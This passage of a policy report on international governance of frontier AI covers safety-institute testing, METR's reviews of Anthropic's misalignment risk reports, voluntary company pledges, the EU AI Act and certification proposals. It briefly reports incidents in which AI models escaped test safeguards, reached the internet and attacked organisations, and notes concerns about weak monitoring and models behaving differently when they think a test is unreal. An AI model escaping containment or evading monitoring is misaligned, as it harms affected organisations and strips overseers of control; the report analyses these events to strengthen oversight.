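The institute handled the aftermath well. It published an incident report on 4 August and has since tightened its security and monitoring and stopped providing internet access by default in its cyber tests. But the case shows that an alliance needs safety rules for its testers as well as for developers. A less experienced institute might not have noticed what the model was doing.

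The third obstacle is access to models. The network's joint exercises relied mostly on models that anyone could download. An institute generally needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, and the developer can attach conditions.

Three reviews by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, show how much the conditions of a review matter. The first, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.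 The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

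Anthropic then announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. METR's next two reviews, in November, dealt with the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR saw far more than before but could publish less. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but says that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

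Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders review its work and disagree publicly. But it set the threshold, chose the reviewer and decided which evidence readers could see, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement. A regulator could not base a fine on evidence that the company is free to withhold. An alliance would need a legal right to see such evidence and a way to share it confidentially among its members.

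Some penalties would be defensible even now. Whether a developer gave the evaluator the promised access by the agreed date is a yes-or-no matter, as is whether it disclosed its test settings. A dangerous result is also firmer evidence than a clean one, because a second institute can try to reproduce it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to think the situation is not real. An alliance could therefore delay a release when two institutes have independently found the same dangerous behaviour.

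### The 2024 plan for international standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed that the institutes help write standards in three groups of states at once. It rated each group on how fast it could work, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it had.

| Grouping | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
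|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

The Seoul signatories have made the most progress, since most of them later formed the network. They have worked fairly quickly, as the paper predicted, but have produced testing guidance rather than safety thresholds. The paper had warned that most institutes would need a wider mandate to set standards. The American centre's mandate covers only voluntary standards, so common thresholds look less likely than they did in 2024.

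The United States and China have begun to talk but have not published a joint standard. A group of Chinese institutions presented itself in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the safety institutes, though it is not in the network. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The paper recommended something close to this channel for the two countries, arguing that planning for emergencies could build trust between rivals.

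The ISO and IEC committee has carried on much as before. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members, including Brazil and India, and had published 31 standards and was preparing 35 more. It has since added standards on assessing the impact of AI systems and on the bodies that audit how organisations manage AI. These standards help a company show customers that it is well run, but they do not specify what a frontier model must be unable to do. The committee normally revises a standard every five years, which is far too slow for a test of frontier models.

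The paper also suggested that the Seoul signatories write standards first and then submit them to the committee, which could win wider acceptance for a small group's work. The network's July 2026 guide would be a reasonable first submission. Its general advice on choosing tests, recording settings and checking automated grades should last longer than any particular test. Countries that distrust the United States might also accept the guide more readily if it came from ISO.

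## Company pledges and government declarations on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

An AI safety institute usually needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and that consent depends largely on voluntary pledges. Companies and governments have agreed to a series of these pledges since 2024. None includes a penalty, so their value depends on how precise each promise is and whether an outsider could notice a breach.

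### What companies promised in Seoul

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

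The next month, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined by February 2025: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the companies' eight commitments. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. It also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

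In Anthropic's framework, for example, one threshold covered models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic had to have stronger security and safeguards ready before a model reached that threshold, and if it didn't, it had to pause.

The Seoul text leaves companies a lot of discretion. It uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times, to qualify testing during training, the use of outside evaluations, consulting governments about thresholds and giving them confidential details. In practice, each company decides what is appropriate. In the last commitment, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could keep that promise by announcing that no outsider takes part.

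### How far companies kept their word

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing by March 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. The number of signatories with a published framework was still 12 in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

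Publishing a document did not always fulfil the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least one part of it. Of the 12 frameworks covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six companies have both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of all signatories had written the strongest Seoul promise into their policies in full.

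*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach only 54 per cent, so the low scores are partly due to demanding criteria. The grades also cover only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly.

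The wording of the companies' commitments is a bigger problem than their scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. Several measure their own risk against competitors' actions, which would let the whole industry lower its standards without any company breaking its commitments. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

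Before checking compliance, an assessor has to decide what a vague commitment requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests translating each commitment into specific controls. For example, a promise to protect a model's weights could become a testable rule that no employee can copy them alone. But the company, or a firm it hires, would choose the controls, much as manufacturers choose their own security claims under the Common Criteria.

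### The industry forum and the G7 questionnaire

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders planned a charter, an advisory board and an executive board, and said the Forum would support work on safety standards and testing. It has since published guidance on what a safety framework should contain. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities in their models.

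The Forum's founding plans included no inspections or penalties. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could enforce the Forum's guidance through their cloud services, as browser makers enforce the rules on certificates, but so far they have not made compliance a condition of selling other developers' models.

The G7's Hiroshima process began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and deal with incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

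Common questions make companies easier to compare than 12 differently organized frameworks do. But the companies write their own answers and the OECD does not verify them, so an outsider can see whether a company has replied but usually can't tell whether the reply is true. Under the Paris Agreement, technical experts at least review what governments report.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

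Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

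Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped and the others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

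This is the free-riding problem from the ten-country example. The argument is sound, but it was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic already had larger competitors. The original pledge was a bet that others would follow, and some did, at least in their written commitments. A pledge to pause only if named rivals also paused would have been easier for Anthropic to keep, for the same reason that treaties use participation thresholds.

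Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some said that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. It is less clear that Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments, which allow a company's approach to "evolve" as long as it explains the change publicly, as Anthropic did. But the commitments also include a promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, and they make no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

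Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external reviews of those reports. Outsiders can check these more easily than a promise about what the company would do in an emergency. METR's October review shows that the reviews can be critical. But the company can rewrite the policy at will, and it had issued three more versions by the end of May.

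The damage to Anthropic's reputation does not seem to have cost it much money. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Nobody can know what it would have raised without the criticism, but an alliance should not count on investors to punish a broken safety pledge.

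Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had already dropped its earlier pledge to pause, which covered training as well as release. The new pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

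### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, after AI systems had escaped test safeguards and broken into real computers, a group of leaders published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
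- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The original 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remained open for other leaders to endorse. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as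 21 countries a day later, which could mean that another country had joined or that Finland was counted twice.

Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the signatories. The leaders were therefore mostly making demands of companies that answer to other governments. They first asked companies to adopt "mandatory" tests, but didn't specify who would make them mandatory, and a company can't impose a legal duty on itself. The signatories could have promised to require the tests in their own markets, but they did not.

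### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration together. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the nine governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies on the first day, so the list changed quickly. Nichols also notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Germany and the European Commission, which had backed the Call, are not on the list either.

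The first of the three commitments is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The published findings would help states that can't run tests themselves, but the text gives no deadline and does not define "non-sensitive".

The wording of the second commitment, on responsibility, varies greatly in strength. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country without such standards. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test its models could therefore cite its existing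 practice as grounds to refuse.

The shutdown promise is much firmer. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can stop any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed. It would not cover downloaded copies of open-weight models, because those are outside the developer's control.

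Under the third commitment, signatories will share information and build early warning systems. Governments promise whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. On incident reporting, however, signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A signatory that never reported an incident would therefore not clearly have broken the commitment.

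Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check than the Paris Declaration, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing the dates.

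### Dumfries House and Manchester

King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, which organised the meeting, published ten principles drawn up in confidential talks with participants. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. According to the principles, AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design. Humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and people should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly. The principles also describe caution with frontier AI as common sense.

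It is unclear who has accepted the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes companies only as contributors and says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. They may influence how executives talk about AI, but nobody could use them to show that a particular model falls short.

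Britain's planned Manchester Compact could become more substantial. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. All six major AI powers missing from the September Call belong to the G20. But the group normally agrees its statements by consensus, so any of them could insist on weaker wording.

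### Which promises an outsider could check

The table sorts the main promises by the three strengths of rule described earlier: declared, reviewed or penalised. It leaves out the Call for Control because its signatories mostly made demands of others.

| Promise | Text | Strength | Could an outsider tell that someone broke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Seoul | Declared, then reviewed by private groups | Yes |
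| Don't develop or deploy a model that stays above the risk threshold | Seoul | Declared | Rarely, because the company sets the threshold and runs most of the tests |
| Answer the questionnaire truthfully | Hiroshima | Declared, with published answers that others can review | Usually not |
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | White House accord | Declared | Yes, if the company has to name the auditor |
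| Publish non-sensitive test findings | Paris | Declared | Only in part, because signatories decide what is sensitive |
| Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Paris | Declared | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Paris | Declared | Only through a drill or after a failure |
| Offer whistleblowers a confidential channel | Paris | Declared | Yes |
| Make AI safe, honest and transparent by design | Dumfries House | Declared | No |

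Most of the promises that outsiders can check concern documents, appointments and procedures. The promises that would do most to prevent harm, such as holding back a dangerous model, are the hardest to check. A signatory can keep every promise that is easy to check and still release an unsafe model.

None of these texts penalises a breach, but a law can add a penalty later. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that also requires incident reports, makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts as one. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. The law would work better if it set minimum contents for the frameworks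 that a regulator could check.

### Do pledges lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of the Seoul commitments expected legislation to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said that the commitments helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that company frameworks did become a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is convincing for SB 53, which requires the same kind of document that companies had been publishing voluntarily. It is less convincing for the AI Act, which the European Parliament passed two months before the Seoul summit, although the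 frameworks influenced the later code of practice that explains how to comply.

Pledges can also give governments a reason to wait. When companies made an earlier set of promises to the White House in 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* said it remained to be seen whether they would help or block regulation. The 2026 accord looks more like a substitute for regulation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards an industry standard, though with open questions. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should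 come first, according to Business Quarter.

The environmental precedents are mixed. The Vienna Convention required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, yet it led to the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, while the Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed once membership became a burden. A pledge seems more likely to lead to a law when it produces something legislators can copy, as the safety frameworks did in California, than when it only commits signatories to act "where appropriate". The Manchester Compact would be more useful if it included a few promises that outsiders can already check, such as publishing a safety framework and giving a named evaluator access before release, and set a date by which each government would make them law.

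## The EU AI Act and proposals to tie market access to safety certification

The European Union has turned some of the AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it. The Act sets a market-access condition, meaning that a company may sell its product in a territory only if the product meets a standard. Some researchers want to extend this idea to an alliance of states that would close their markets to AI from badly regulated countries.

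### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about twice that, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A company has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

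The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists among these risks chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model's weights from theft.

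Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice in 2025 that fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. They also have outsiders test the model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15.

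Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that refuse are still bound by the Act, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that they have to show in some other way that they comply.

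A breach can cost a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, its spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

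### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety across the whole office.

The EU AI Act was first tested that summer by the Hugging Face break-in and by a second case, in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

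The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

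On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies whether this exemption applies as the open question, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An alliance should avoid this dispute by writing a rule that applies as soon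 as a company begins to train or use a model internally.

Lawmakers have also amended the Act. The "AI Omnibus" postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). Enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule.

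### Certifying states instead of companies

The AI Act examines companies one at a time. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed examining their governments instead, much as the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering do. The plan has five steps:

1. A group of states agrees on minimum rules and founds an International AI Organization.
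2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the rules and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
3. Certified states ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country.
4. They also stop exporting key inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified countries.
5. After a transition period, a state has to have both bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

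The fifth step is the cleverest because the bans apply automatically. Punishing an offender usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. With automatic bans, a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to persuade the others to change the rules. But if one large market left, others might follow, and the bans could collapse.

National regulators would license models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. Because each government would inspect its own developers, the international body would learn few trade secrets, so the United States or China should accept this plan more readily than foreign inspections. But a government that wants its developers to beat their competitors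 has a reason to inspect them leniently, so the international body would need to judge each country's results as well as its laws.

Trager and colleagues cite the anti-money-laundering body, whose standards 76 per cent of countries met in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The rise is good evidence that outside pressure changes laws, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering, which they acknowledge is hard to measure.

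The import ban looks harder to apply now than it did in 2023. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes or write its software. So many companies use AI that the ban might cover almost any product. A ban on selling or hosting the uncertified models themselves would be narrower, but members could enforce it. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could move a risky project into its defence ministry.

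### Two other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The existing network has no such power, and its members have struggled to get the same score when testing the same model.

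Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines four institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs in advance, and could eventually refuse permission for a run or a release. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed its checks could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint public-private project. This project would create a conflict of interest, because the governments that set the rules would also own the leading developer.

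| | Who checks whom? | What triggers the rules? | What does an offender lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission checks companies | 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or access to the EU market |
| Trager and colleagues | A new organisation checks states, which check companies | About 10²⁴ operations | Members' markets and chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes oversee audits of developers | A computing threshold | Permission to continue development |
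| Belfield | A new agency checks states, which check companies | 10²⁶ operations at first | Advanced chips |

Belfield's penalty relies on the AI chip industry being concentrated. He writes that many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Restricting market access, by contrast, works even against a developer that already has all the chips it needs, but only if that developer wants to sell to the alliance's members.

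### When a developer gives up a market

Suppose a developer has sales of 100 a year, 20 of them in member countries. (All figures are invented, and other costs are ignored.) Meeting the standard costs 5, and the delay while evaluators test each model costs another 10 in lost sales. The developer keeps 85 if it complies and 80 if it leaves the members' markets, so it complies. If members account for only 10 of its sales, it keeps 90 by leaving, so it leaves.

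Tying market access to safety certification works only while the members' markets are worth more to a developer than the cost of complying. Suppose compliance costs 15 and two groups of countries have markets worth 10 each. If the groups set different rules, the developer would leave both markets rather than comply. If they shared one standard, the developer would pay 15 for a single set of tests and keep access to markets worth 20.

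Developers can also release a model late in member countries and on time everywhere else. If members account for 20 of a developer's sales, the delay costs it 2 instead of 10, and complying costs 7 in total. Even if members account for only 10, the developer would spend 6 to keep sales of 10. It therefore stays in the members' market, but people elsewhere get the model before the tests are finished and can use it to attack members. Requiring tests before release anywhere would close this gap, but it would drive out developers that sell little to members.

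The example also suggests that the EU's fines alone are too small to deter cheating. A developer that secretly skipped the tests would save 15, while the maximum fine for one breach would be 3. If the Commission also barred the model from the market for a year, the developer would lose 23 in total, and cheating would be unprofitable if the chance of getting caught were above about 65 per cent (15 ÷ 23). Repeated fines and a damaged reputation would lower that figure, but the power to withdraw a model probably still matters more than the fine.

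Mistakes weaken the incentive to comply. If the alliance wrongly shut out one in four honest developers for a year, complying would be worth an average of 80 (85 minus a quarter of 20), no more than leaving. Unreliable tests could therefore drive away companies that intended to comply.

### What an inspector can verify

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

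Computing use is the most promising of these to verify, because data centres are large and chips are countable. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would record the training run, and an inspector could repeat parts of it to check whether the results matched the snapshots. Belfield describes a lighter method, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. Neither method covers unregistered chips, and a developer could split a run among several data centres to keep each part below the reporting limit. Trager and colleagues would therefore require data centres to report customers that train frontier models.

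The EU can fine a company for submitting misleading documents. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a model, which give it at least two sources of information besides the developer.

Tests of the model are the hardest to turn into a certificate. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet serve as a "certification" of safety. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's objection that a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from a test that would convince a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial comparing novices with and without the model. A clear result could justify a sales ban, but a good trial may take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

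The burden of proof therefore matters. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have both written treaty proposals, want developers to show that theirs is safe. With today's tests, whichever side bears the burden will often fail to meet it. A baseline could divide the burden by requiring the developer to prove that it ran the required tests, and the regulator to have evidence of a specific danger before blocking a model that had undergone them.

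### Do computing thresholds still work?

The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The lowest threshold is about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page.

Belfield assumes that progress will keep coming largely from more computing power, and admits that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his institutions. Such improvements now seem to have happened. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Belfield's starting threshold would miss most of the company's 2026 models, but the EU's threshold is a tenth as high and may still cover them.

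If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that required 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would require about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and 1.2 × 10²³ in 2028. A regulator would have to lower the threshold by almost 99 per cent over those four years to keep covering it. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or let it reason for longer when someone uses it, and experts disagree about whether to count that computation.

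Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had usually been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which companies have crossed a threshold, so regulators need the companies' own records. Trager and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested that regulators compare models' computing use with their test scores. This would show how fast algorithms are improving without revealing how the algorithms work.

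Besides models above its computing threshold, an alliance could cover any model that matches a listed frontier model on agreed tests, and any developer above a certain size. California's SB 53 already combines a computing threshold with a revenue test of $500 million a year for its strictest duties. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold serves a similar purpose, provided the AI Office notices them in time.

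### Open-weight models

Restricting market access gives an alliance little power over a developer that releases its model for free. In the example, a company with no sales in member countries would lose none by being shut out, so it won't pay 15 to comply. Anyone in those countries can still download the model.

The AI Act covers free models as well as paid ones. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk. But a developer outside Europe with no European assets could ignore a fine.

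The Act also has a gap for modified models. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that alters someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

Members can still regulate businesses on their own territory. They could forbid websites to host an uncertified model and cloud companies to run it, using the fingerprint check described for private gatekeepers. Banks and hospitals, which an open-weight developer may eventually want as paying customers, would mostly obey, but a criminal renting a few chips abroad would not. For the most dangerous abilities, an alliance would have to persuade the developer or its government before the weights became public.

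### Objections under trade law

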